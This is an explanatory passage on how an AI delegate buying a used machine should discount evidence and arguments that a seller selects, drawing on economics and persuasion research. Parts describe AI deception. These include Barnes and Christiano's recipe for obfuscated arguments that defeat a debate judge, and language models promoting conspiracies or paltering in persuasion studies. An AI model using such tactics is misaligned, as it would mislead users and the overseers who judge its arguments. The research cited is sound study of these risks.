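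Some senders were more honest than the theory assumes, so it is fairer to compare receivers' guesses with the best response to what senders actually did. Farina and colleagues calculate that response from how often senders used each message for each color of urn. Their regressions put the best answer to an A from fifty balls at roughly 0.55. For messages of the same quality, moving from N = 1 to N = 50 should have lowered guesses by 26 points out of 100, but it lowered them by 17. With three balls shown, moving from N = 3 to N = 50 should have lowered guesses by 43 points, but it lowered them by 28. In both cases, receivers made about two-thirds of the correction that would have earned them the most.

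The errors were larger when the evidence was selected. Receivers guessed about 5 points too high when the sender had only one ball to show, and 10 to 12 points too high when the sender picked one ball from a pool of ten or fifty. The exception was the treatment with three balls out of ten, where the average error was under 5 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

How much the receivers learned also depends on how consistently they used what they saw. The next table compares the model's prediction for the balls the students actually drew with the information in the senders' messages and in the receivers' guesses.

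| Treatment | Predicted informativeness | Informativeness of senders' messages | Informativeness of receivers' guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 of 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

With fifty balls, senders revealed far more information than the theory predicts, largely because of the minority who were averse to deception. Receivers did not use much of it. When senders showed three of the fifty balls, an ideal receiver could have reached 0.39, but the student receivers reached 0.15.

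Farina and colleagues suggest that a mixture of naive receivers and receivers who understand the sender's strategy would produce these errors. An average guess of 0.64 could therefore come from some people applying the full discount and others applying none, or from a typical person applying about half of it. The difference matters to a principal choosing a delegate, because a naive delegate would overpay every time a seller had a large file.

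The students also had advantages that delegates rarely have. They knew N, K and the exact contents of both urns, and after each round they saw everything the sender had left out. They still fell short, which suggests that people will do worse in an ordinary negotiation, where a buyer may never learn what was in the file.

### Changing N or K

In the model, a buyer or regulator gains little by requiring the seller to show K records when the file is large, because the seller already does so. In the treatments with N above K, senders showed between 95% and 100% of the balls they were allowed to. A ban on selection is hard to enforce, since proving selection requires either an audit or enough repeated cases to expose a pattern.

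A buyer can instead name the particular items it wants, as a recruiter might ask for specific parts of a candidate's work history. This lowers N but also removes the revelation effect, so it can backfire. When a seller shows three records, reducing its file from ten records to three lowers the predicted informativeness from 0.85 to 0.70.

In theory, asking for more items, which raises K, always helps as long as the receiver can cope with them. Among the students, raising K from 1 to 3 increased the informativeness of their guesses from 0.26 to 0.62 when N was 10. It made no reliable difference when N was 50, where three items are still a very small part of the pool.

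When attention is the main constraint, Farina and colleagues suggest compressing the evidence, as nutrition labels do by reducing a lot of data on food to a few standard figures. A delegate could ask for a certified count of each grade in the file. The count would have to be verifiable too, and any summary loses some detail.

### When known selection helps the delegate

An A stops being informative in a large pool only because the grades have a maximum. Once nearly every seller can show an A, better sellers have no higher grade to set them apart. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) study measurements that may have no maximum, and find that without one, selection can make evidence more informative, however large the pool becomes.

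In the simplest version of their model, the sender has k measurements, each equal to the true value plus a random error, and shows the evaluator only the highest. The evaluator knows k and how the errors are distributed. Suppose the seller of the machine can run a test that estimates its remaining life, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 100 hours. The seller runs the test ten times and shows the highest reading.

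That reading is too high by 154 hours on average, but the delegate can subtract 154. The highest error varies from one set of ten tests to the next with a standard deviation of only 59 hours, so the corrected reading is considerably more precise than a single unselected reading and about as precise as the average of three.

The upper tail of a normal distribution is thin, so very large errors are rare and the highest of ten usually falls within a narrow range. With a thicker tail, such as that of the exponential distribution, the highest error might be large or enormous, and the delegate cannot tell which. If exponential errors also have a standard deviation of 100 hours, the highest of ten has a standard deviation of 124 hours, so selection makes the evidence worse than a single error drawn at random would.

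Di Tillio and colleagues find exactly where the boundary lies. Let F(ε) be the probability that an error is below ε, and plot

log(−log F(ε))

against ε. If the curve is concave, bending downward like an arch, a larger pool always helps the evaluator, across a broad class of decisions. If it is convex, a larger pool always hurts. The curve is a straight line only for the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model extremes such as the highest flood in a year. The highest of k Gumbel errors has the same distribution as a single one, shifted up by a constant, so the evaluator subtracts the constant and is neither better nor worse off. Normal errors give a concave curve and exponential errors a convex one. For evaluators who see several of the highest measurements, Di Tillio and colleagues prove a similar result under a somewhat stronger condition, which normal errors also meet.

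They also argue that seeing the higher of two measurements and seeing the lower cannot both be worse for an evaluator than seeing one at random. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of the two to show. This is the same as showing one at random, and telling the evaluator how the coin landed can only help. The machine's grades are symmetric, with As as common among sound machines as Ds are among faulty ones, which is why the best of two records has an informativeness of 0.55, against 0.48 for a random record.

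If errors are normally distributed, the largest error becomes more predictable as the pool grows, and in the limit the evaluator learns the true value exactly. With some other distributions, a larger pool improves the estimate only up to a point. A delegate facing a seller with a large file should therefore prefer raw readings to letter grades. A seller with fifty test results can almost always find one that earns an A, but the highest reading will still tend to be higher for a better machine.

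Selection loses more information when errors have thick tails. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) models a sender who chooses one true anecdote from many and wants a slightly different action from the one the receiver would choose. Even this small disagreement can lead the sender to pick an extreme anecdote, although the sender very probably has one that would reveal the truth almost exactly. The receiver corrects for the slant but cannot recover the lost precision. With thick-tailed errors, a receiver may do better listening to a like-minded person with only a few anecdotes than to an expert with many anecdotes and different aims.

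The benefits that Di Tillio and colleagues describe also require the evaluator to get the size of the pool right. If the delegate subtracts 154 hours because it believes the seller ran ten tests, but the seller ran fifty, the delegate will overestimate the machine's life by about 71 hours.

### When the delegate does not know N

Sometimes the delegate can work out the size of the pool. If the law requires a yearly inspection, an eight-year-old machine should have about eight inspection records. Often the delegate has only a rough idea of the size and should assign probabilities to the plausible sizes.

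Suppose the delegate thinks the file is equally likely to hold one, ten or fifty records, whatever the machine's condition. Averaged over the three sizes, the chance of seeing an A is 82% for a sound machine and 58% for a faulty one, so after seeing an A the delegate should put the probability that the machine is sound at 0.58. Averaging the three answers in the earlier table (0.82, 0.60 and 0.50) would wrongly give 0.64, because it ignores that sellers with large files show As more often. An A is therefore evidence of a large file, and should lower the delegate's probability that the file holds only one record from 0.33 to 0.13.

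Seeing a B has the opposite effect. It raises the probability that the file has only one record to 0.58, because a seller with ten or fifty records would probably have had something better. The probability of soundness after a B is then 0.32, compared with 0.008 when the delegate knows there are ten records. Uncertainty about N therefore makes weak evidence count less against soundness, and it also makes strong evidence from a small file count less in favor.

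*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) works through a case in which a seller chooses a test, repeats it in private and shows the buyer one result. The product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the buyer will adopt it only if the probability that it is good is at least 0.75. The number of tests the seller can run is random, and the buyer knows only how likely each number is. In one version, the seller can run two tests on average and chooses a test that every good product passes and a bad product passes 20% of the time. If the seller had run the test only once, a pass would mean the product was good with probability 0.83. Because the seller can repeat the test, a bad product produces a pass to show one time in three, so the buyer should put the probability at exactly 0.75.

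If the seller can run ten tests on average, it has to pick a stricter one, which a bad product passes less than 5% of the time. After a pass, the buyer's belief should again be 0.75. A buyer who is rightly suspicious can thus force the seller to offer evidence that looks stronger. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* points out that showing an unexpected kind of test may also change what the buyer believes about how many others the seller could have run.

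Theorists disagree about whether a seller loses by having a hidden capacity. Arieli and Stewart find that, under fairly general conditions, there is an equilibrium in which the seller does as well as if it could commit in advance to publishing the result of a single test. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* finds that the seller always does worse than this when the buyer knows little about its capacity and the seller could gain from selective disclosure. Differences between the models may explain the conflict. In the second, the seller first commits to a public test and then secretly runs others, and the solution concept rules out some equilibria that Arieli and Stewart allow.

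Uncertainty about N also affects some sellers much more than others. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) studies senders with large datasets who can drop any observations. A sender with bad news drops observations until the rest look like a complete, smaller dataset from a sender with good news. For example, the owner of the faulty machine with twenty records, two of them As, could show two As, a B and a C. A sound machine with four records would typically have about the same mix, and including the C makes the set look complete.

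A delegate that knew there were twenty records would not be misled. One that thinks there might be only four has to allow for both possibilities, so it gives an honest owner with four records less credit than the file deserves. Gao finds that, in general, senders with plenty of data and bad news gain, while those with little data or good news lose. The scope for imitation grows with the receiver's uncertainty about how much data there is, and disappears as that uncertainty does, since nothing in this model stops a sender from showing its whole dataset. An honest seller with a short file therefore has good reason to help the delegate confirm its length.

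Restricting how the seller selects can help even if N stays unknown. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2022) gives the example of a new hedge fund that trades with its own money before opening to investors. Investors don't know when the trading began, so the manager can cut off a bad start and show only the later returns. However long the record shown is, the real one might be longer, but the manager cannot drop a bad month from the middle. With twenty records, a seller that may show any subset has more than a million choices, while one that must show an unbroken run up to the present has only 21, including showing nothing.

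### Cheap candidates

Inspection records accumulate slowly, and each one costs money. With other kinds of evidence, the opponent can make the pool as large as it likes. It might compare the machine with competing machines on hundreds of measures and show only the most flattering chart. An AI opponent could do this in minutes.

Suppose a chart as flattering as the one shown turns up in 10% of comparisons if the machine is a good buy and in 1% if it is not. If the opponent made only one comparison, the likelihood ratio is 10. If it made ten and would show any such chart it found, the ratio is 6.8. At a hundred comparisons the ratio is 1.6, and at a thousand it is about 1, so the chart is worthless. An item keeps most of its weight if the number of attempts is well below a threshold, here 100, which is one divided by the 1% chance that a single attempt would succeed for a bad machine. Evidence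 that a bad machine could almost never produce therefore keeps most of its weight even after a great deal of searching, and evidence that it could never produce needs no discount for the size of the pool.

In *Strategic Private Experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) model a sender that chooses how many imperfect signals to gather. It gathers them one at a time, in private, and can hide the unfavorable ones. It can still persuade a decision maker if the signals are precise enough and it reveals enough favorable ones. But if the number it can reveal is limited, persuasion becomes impossible once the sender has too much at stake. The decision maker knows that such a sender will keep gathering signals until it has the permitted number of favorable ones, whatever the truth.

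Whether an opponent has too much at stake depends on how much effort another attempt takes. If software reduces that effort to almost nothing, even an opponent with a modest interest in the deal can keep searching, so a delegate that reads only one or two charts should give those charts very little weight. A delegate that can read many more is harder to mislead, because the opponent must then find many good charts instead of one.

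The number of attempts can also overstate the size of the pool. The calculation above treats each comparison as independent, but a thousand charts drawn from the same data will mostly repeat one another. If they amount to only ten independent attempts, the likelihood ratio is still 6.8, and a delegate that applied the discount for a thousand would disregard good evidence.

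## Why the most convincing argument need not be sound

An opponent can select its reasoning as well as its facts, as in the earlier example of the service log. Suppose the seller gives the delegate the complete inspection file and six years of vibration readings, then adds a four-page analysis concluding that the main bearing has at least five good years left. The analysis uses only readings the delegate already has.

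An ideal Bayesian would learn nothing from the argument, because it would have worked out everything the readings imply as soon as it saw them. Real delegates, human or software, have limited time and skill, and they often hold the evidence for a conclusion without having drawn it. A good argument can then be as useful to them as new data. But the argument may contain a flaw that the delegate misses. For example, the analysis might assume that wear grows in proportion to running hours, when wear on this kind of bearing speeds up with age. The seller could have sent such an analysis without planting the mistake or even noticing it, by commissioning several and choosing one that favored its side.

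### The hidden flaw

Suppose a true claim always has an argument that passes the delegate's inspection. Every argument for a false claim has a flaw somewhere, but the delegate overlooks the flaw 2% of the time. If the seller tried only one argument and it passes, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.02, or 50. If the seller tried N arguments and sent one that it knew would pass, the ratio is

1 / (1 − 0.98^N)

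The table gives this ratio and the ratio for a more careful delegate that overlooks one flaw in a thousand. The prior is 0.5.

| Arguments tried | Likelihood ratio if 2% of flawed arguments pass | Probability that the claim is true | Likelihood ratio if 0.1% pass | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.98 | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 0.85 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 0.54 | 10.5 | 0.91 |
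| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 0.61 |

If the seller claims the machine is sound and charges $38,000 for it, the less careful delegate should buy only if the seller tried 27 arguments or fewer.

The arithmetic is the same as for the flattering charts in the previous section, but the delegate can partly control how often a flawed argument passes by checking more carefully. It had no such control over how often a bad machine yielded a flattering chart, because that depended on the machine.

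As with the charts, the formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If the seller's hundred arguments all rest on the same mistake about wear, the delegate will catch all of them or none, and the ratio stays near 50. If the seller learns from each rejection, or can rehearse on a copy of the delegate's software, its later arguments will pass more than 2% of the time. A seller with no idea what the delegate will notice can't tell which arguments are likely to pass, so a large pool gives it no advantage.

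The assumption that true claims always have a passing argument is also generous. If a sound argument passes only 20% of the time, perhaps because the subject is difficult, the ratio for a single attempt drops from 50 to 10. After a hundred attempts the ratio is still about 1.15, because by then nearly all true claims and most false ones have a passing argument.

A delegate that can reliably check an argument does not need to trust its source. In a formal proof, the author writes every step in a language that a computer can check, and the checker rejects any step that does not follow. Practically no false claim can pass, so the proof is equally reliable whether its author made one attempt or a million, and whether the author is a friend or an opponent. The delegate still has to read the premises, because a valid proof that the bearing will last five years at half load does not help a principal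 who plans to run the machine at full load. Few arguments in a negotiation can be checked this way in full, but parts of them can. If the seller says that its financing plan costs less than a bank loan, the delegate can recompute the payments, regardless of who suggested the comparison.

### Arguments too long to check

Checking becomes less reliable as arguments get longer. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe how this undermined their tests of debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems in which two debaters defend opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. In tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but could not say which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments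 problem.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know to be a product of smaller primes, although nobody has published the primes. When the debaters are asked whether the number has such factors, the honest one cites a test that detects whether they exist, with a proof that the test works. The dishonest one picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of those statements is false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing where the factors lie. The honest debater can only say that the argument contains an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could detect this particular trick, but they could not find a way to tell honest from dishonest arguments on the physics questions that their debaters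 argued about.

In their recipe, the arguer does not need to know where the error is. It starts with an answer and picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. It argues that this claim is true and implies the answer, then keeps defending each new claim the same way. After enough rounds, either it is defending something true or it has made several false claims that the other side has let pass.

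Spot checks don't help much when an unsound argument has only one bad step. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold, and an unsound version would have one bad step. A delegate that checks ten steps at random has a 10% chance of finding it, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.9, or 1.11, in favor of soundness. If an unsound version would have twenty bad steps, the same ten checks would find at least one about 90% of the time, and the ratio would be about 10. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a large argument when it is small enough to search completely or robust enough that only many errors together could overturn it.

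A delegate should therefore give more weight to a conclusion with several separate supports than to one that depends on a long chain of reasoning. It should also hesitate to concede merely because it cannot find a mistake. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. A purchasing manager who has watched forty of these bearings fail in their seventh year has good reason to doubt the seller's analysis, even if all four pages look right.

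### Truth plus appeal

When a delegate can't check every step, it has to fall back on how convincing the argument seems. Persuasiveness is how far an argument moves its audience, and a simple model splits it into two parts:

persuasiveness = truth + appeal

Truth here means how strongly the argument supports its conclusion. Appeal means everything else that persuades the delegate, such as clear prose, a confident tone or a story that flatters the buyer. The delegate observes only the sum of truth and appeal.

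Suppose that truth and appeal vary independently across the seller's possible arguments, and that each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of any score is then truth, so an argument that scores 4 has an expected truth of 2. In general, truth's expected share of the score is its variance divided by the sum of the two variances. A delegate that takes scores at face value will overrate the arguments that impress it most. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect some disappointment, because part of that option's lead probably comes from an error in its favor.

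In this version of the model, the delegate can correct the scores simply by halving them. More persuasive arguments are still truer on average. If the seller sends the most persuasive of a hundred arguments, its expected score is about 3.5 and its expected truth about 1.8, well above the pool's average of 0.

The remedy fails if appeal occasionally takes extreme values. Suppose one argument in a thousand has a quirk that makes its appeal ten times as variable as usual. Such an argument might exploit a blind spot in the delegate, or happen to contain a phrase that the delegate's software overreacts to.

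| Persuasiveness score | Expected truth if all appeal is normal | Expected truth if one argument in 1,000 has the quirk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

An argument that scores 4 is almost certainly ordinary. An ordinary argument would almost never score 8, so an argument with that score almost certainly has the quirk, and its score is very weak evidence of its truth. The delegate should therefore trust the argument that scores 4 more.

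Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once people start optimizing for it. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* finds that how hard to optimize for a flawed measure depends heavily on how its errors are distributed. Pushing for a higher score keeps improving the real outcome if the errors are light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are very rare, but it may not if they are heavy-tailed.

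*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a precise version. Let V be the truth of an argument and X its appeal, and suppose they are independent. Suppose also that V has a finite average, and that X is "subexponential", which roughly means that when the sum of two independent draws is enormous, one of them is nearly always enormous by itself. Finally, suppose that very large values are sufficiently rarer for V than for X. Then, as the threshold t grows,

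E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V]

Here E[V] is the average truth of all arguments in the pool, and the left side is the average truth of those that score at least t. In the limit, the most persuasive arguments are on average no truer than arguments picked at random.

Assuming that the error is independent of the goal is optimistic, because the error often works against the goal. The discussion under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that the paper makes this assumption to show that optimization can fail even without such opposition. An honest estimate of a bearing's life, for example, comes with a range and a list of conditions, which make it less appealing than "five more years, easily." If appeal has twice the standard deviation of truth and a correlation of −0.75 with it, each extra point of persuasiveness lowers expected truth by a quarter of a point, even though both are normally distributed.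 For heavy-tailed errors, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case without independence in which the expected value of the goal falls to zero as the score rises. The goal can't be negative in that example, so this is the worst possible result, and worse than choosing at random.

What the opponent selects for also matters. A seller who looks for the most persuasive argument overall will select partly for truth, because truth helps to persuade. But if the seller has already chosen an argument and pays a copywriter to try a hundred wordings, the seller is selecting for appeal alone. The most appealing wording will score about 2.5 for appeal on average, but the argument will be no truer. If its truth is 0, a delegate that halves the score will credit it with about 1.25 points of truth it doesn't have. A delegate that knows about the copywriter should instead subtract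 2.5, just as it subtracted 154 hours from the best of ten test readings.

The owner of a faulty machine cannot give a sound argument that it works, because no argument for a false conclusion is sound. The owner can choose only how well to hide the flaw in the argument.

### Measuring persuasion against accuracy

Experiments can measure how accurate persuasive arguments are. The largest so far, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the persuasive effect is the difference between their ratings after the conversation and those of a control group that had no such conversation. An AI model with web search scored the accuracy of 466,769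 claims from the conversations. On a subset of claims, its scores correlated 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

One method tested by Hackenburg and colleagues closely resembles an opponent choosing from a pool of arguments. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes in belief, picked the one to send. With open-source models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points from a baseline of 7.3, but lowered the share of claims rated accurate by 2.22 percentage points. If truth and appeal were independent, selecting replies on the sum of the two should have raised accuracy a little, so the drop suggests a mild conflict between them.

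Other changes to the models had larger effects on accuracy.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Send the reply predicted to persuade most (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Train on earlier persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| Use the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
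| Tell the model to use fabricated information (Llama 405B) | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

The last row suggests that the falsehoods did not persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues find that the number of checkable claims mattered more, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. When instructed to focus on facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The inaccuracy therefore looks like a byproduct of making so many claims. A delegate impressed by the quantity of an opponent's evidence should check a few items before giving that quantity any weight.

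Across the three experiments, 81% of the claims were still accurate. Political positions seldom have an agreed right answer, so the study could measure the accuracy of the claims but not of the conclusions.

Conspiracy theories come closer to having right answers. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then discussed the theory with an AI model instructed to argue for or against it. Automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false, so the model arguing against a theory was nearly always defending the correct position. The table shows how far average belief moved in the direction the model argued, on a scale from 0 to 100.

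| Model | Arguing for the conspiracy | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to argue truthfully | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The models were allowed to lie unless their instructions required truthful arguments, and being right gave them no consistent advantage. Participants who talked with the version of GPT-4o without safeguards rated its arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than its arguments against it (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5). Costello and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against conspiracies despite instructions to promote them, lowering belief by 14 points.

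Very large changes of mind were somewhat better evidence of truth. In the experiment with safeguards removed, 16% of people who heard the case against their conspiracy moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. These rates give a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 in favor of the side that moved them. Part of the gap may be an artifact, though, because average belief started at 55, which left more room to fall than to rise.

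Instructing GPT-4o to argue truthfully cut the effect of its promoting conspiracies by roughly two-thirds. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which it declined to make the case. When it did make the case, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect, although only about 6% of all the claims it made for conspiracies under this instruction were plainly false. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. Barnes and Christiano found the same tactic in their debates, where a dishonest debater could make a series of correct claims with a misleading overall implication. They let the honest debater challenge the implication directly. A delegate can do the same by asking whether the opponent's facts, if all true, would make the conclusion likely.

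Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025), in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, more directly compared lying with selecting facts. They used language models to write news articles with a positive or negative slant, built from selected facts, exaggerations or fabrications, and randomly assigned people to read them. The fabrications had a large effect on readers' feelings and opinions, but no larger than that of true statements selected from mainstream news coverage. So although a delegate needs to verify each fact, much of the danger remains, because its opponent can still mislead it with a selection of true ones.

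Some evidence suggests that truthful messages persuade better. *Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,607 participants. Two of the experiments tested persuasion. People wrote short messages to convince others of a claim, using information they believed was true, information they believed was false, or whatever they liked. In a parallel experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote the messages under the same instructions. Messages meant to be truthful were more persuasive. According to *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* (Setionago, 2026), false messages often made readers believe the claim less, and writers who were free to choose stayed almost as truthful as those told to be accurate.

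The experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Costello and colleagues used more capable models, longer conversations and topics on which participants were undecided. Fay and colleagues also compared typical true messages with typical false ones, whereas an opponent needs only one false argument that works. In the hidden-flaw calculation, a single argument for a true claim is fifty times as likely to pass as one for a false claim, but that advantage almost disappears after a hundred attempts.

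People also tend to overestimate how much of an advantage truth has. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, had 100 students each record two 30-second videos, one describing a real news event and one an invented event. The students earned money if a viewer believed them. They expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones. Viewers actually believed 56% and 52%, so a video seeming true had a likelihood ratio of about 1.08, which would raise a probability of 0.50 to only 0.52.

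This overconfidence makes some human opponents more honest than they need to be. When Gneezy and Serra-Garcia offered other students double pay for lying, 81% lied if the payment didn't depend on being believed, but only 33% did if they had to convince a viewer to get it.

### Why the delegate cannot model the speaker completely

If persuasiveness is a poor guide, a delegate might try to reason entirely from why the opponent said what it did. The AI researcher Abram Demski has shown that no computer program can do this perfectly. His result concerns a listener that meets four conditions:

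- A program can compute the listener's probability for any statement.
- The probabilities are consistent, so that a statement and its negation add up to 1.
- The listener believes that the speaker is honest, and so considers a statement at least as probable as the event that the speaker will make it.
- The listener is open-minded about the speaker, giving some probability to every computable procedure by which the speaker might choose what to say.

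No listener can meet all four conditions, though each sounds reasonable. Suppose the speaker recites, one after another, the theorems that follow from the standard axioms of arithmetic. The listener initially gave some probability to the speaker following this procedure, and that probability eventually passes 50% as the recital continues. From then on, the listener must assign more than 50% to every theorem, including those it has not heard yet, because the speaker is honest and will probably get to them. It must assign less than 50% to every statement that the axioms refute, because the negation of such a statement is a theorem. Anyone could then use the listener to sort provable statements from refutable ones, but logicians have proved that no program can do that for all such statements.

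The problem arises because a Bayesian who accepts a hypothesis about a speaker must immediately accept everything it implies, however long the derivation. In a negotiation over a used machine, the practical consequences are modest. The delegate can consider a few selection rules, as in the earlier examples, and accept that its list may be incomplete. But it has no exact method to use when an opponent does something none of those rules would predict.

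### Learned helplessness

A cruder response is to stop believing arguments. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Scott Alexander, 2013) describes a friend in business who complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing an argument, because they would grant that it was valid and still not accept its conclusion. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, came to think that these people had a point. When he read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky, the account of the ancient world seemed obviously correct, then the rebuttals did, and then the replies to the rebuttals. Other fringe historians were just as convincing, even though they contradicted one another.

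Alexander concluded that on such subjects his sense of being convinced carried no information. If false arguments feel just as convincing as true ones, the likelihood ratio of a convincing argument is 1, and the correct response is to keep the prior. On ancient history, he chose to defer to the experts. He called this habit "epistemic learned helplessness," after experiments in which animals stopped trying to escape electric shocks once they had learned that nothing they did made a difference.

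The habit protects people who can't tell good arguments from bad ones, but it also makes them immune to good arguments. Alexander was glad that some people never fully acquire it, because surprising ideas can gain acceptance only if somebody takes them seriously.

The hidden-flaw example shows how much each mistake can cost the principal. At a price of $38,000, a delegate that ignores arguments never buys the machine, so the principal gains and loses nothing. A second delegate overlooks 2% of flaws and buys whenever an argument passes its check. On average, it gains the principal about $3,400 per machine offered if the seller tried ten arguments, but loses about $6,100 if the seller tried a hundred.

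## What silence, rival advocates and the delegate's own questions reveal

A delegate can learn from a seller's choice to withhold a record, as long as it knows the record exists. Under some conditions, this inference is strong enough to make the seller disclose everything.

### How concealment unravels

Suppose the delegate knows that the seller has exactly one inspection record, which the seller can show or withhold. This time the price is not fixed, and the delegate will pay whatever it estimates the machine is worth.

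| Grade | Probability of soundness | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | $42,700 |
| B | 0.56 | $32,200 |
| C | 0.44 | $27,800 |
| D | 0.18 | $17,300 |

If the delegate read nothing into silence, it would offer a silent seller $30,000. Sellers with an A or a B can get more than that by showing their records, so they show them. The delegate can then infer that a silent seller has a C or a D, so it puts the probability of soundness at 0.30 and offers $22,000. Sellers with a C can get more than that by showing their records, so they do too. Only sellers with a D still have a reason to stay silent, and the delegate offers them $17,300, the same amount they would get by showing the D.

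Economists call this unraveling and credit it to Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*. In Milgrom's version, a seller holds several pieces of data and a buyer decides how many units to buy. A seller could always show everything, so the buyer's estimate is never lower than the full data would justify. The buyer's estimates must also average out to the prior, as they would under full disclosure, so none can be higher either.

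Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude in this equilibrium "extreme skepticism". It applies to vague statements as well as to silence. If the seller says the machine earned "at least a C," the delegate should assume it earned a C, because a seller with a B would have said so.

Milgrom points out that the proof relies on the strong assumption that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the data. Few buyers of used machinery can verify both.

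### When silence proves less

The seller may have nothing to show, a possibility economists have studied since a 1985 paper by Dye. Suppose some sellers lost their only record when the machine changed hands and can't prove it. Suppose also that the loss was equally likely for sound and faulty machines. Sellers with bad grades can then stay silent and be mistaken for those with no record.

| Chance that the seller has no record | Grades that sellers hide | Probability of soundness after silence |
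|---|---|---|
| 0% | D | 0.18 |
| 10% | D | 0.27 |
| 50% | D | 0.43 |
| 90% | C and D | 0.49 |

Silence lowers the delegate's estimate in every row, but only slightly in the last. Before interpreting silence, the delegate therefore has to estimate how likely it is that the evidence exists. A missing certificate for a compulsory inspection should lower its estimate much more than a missing vibration test that few owners commission. This suspicion also hurts honest sellers who have no record. With a 10% chance of loss, the delegate values their machines at about $20,900, although they are worth $30,000 on average.

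Disclosure can also be expensive. If a certified copy of the record costs $500, every seller with a C or better will still buy one, and only those with a D will stay silent. But if proving the grade means stopping production for a week, which costs the seller $12,000, only sellers with an A will do it. Silence could then mean a B, a C or a D, and the probability of soundness after silence is 0.38. The delegate should compare the cost of showing the evidence with what the seller would gain by showing it. It can also offer to pay the cost, which makes a refusal much more informative.

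In bargaining, disclosure can hurt the side that discloses because the other side will use the information. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, consider a buyer who can prove how much a product is worth to it before the seller names a final price. A buyer who proves the exact figure will be charged that figure and gain nothing from the purchase, so nothing forces concealment to unravel. Ali and colleagues find that the same situation can support full disclosure, partial disclosure or none. The machine's seller is in a similar position with its lowest acceptable price. Its silence about that price has no fixed meaning, so the delegate should not conclude that the price must be low.

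Finally, unraveling depends on the delegate rewarding each small improvement in the evidence. A delegate that can only accept or reject a fixed price does not do that. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, note that sellers of high-quality products may then be content to be grouped with sellers of somewhat worse products, as long as the buyer still buys.

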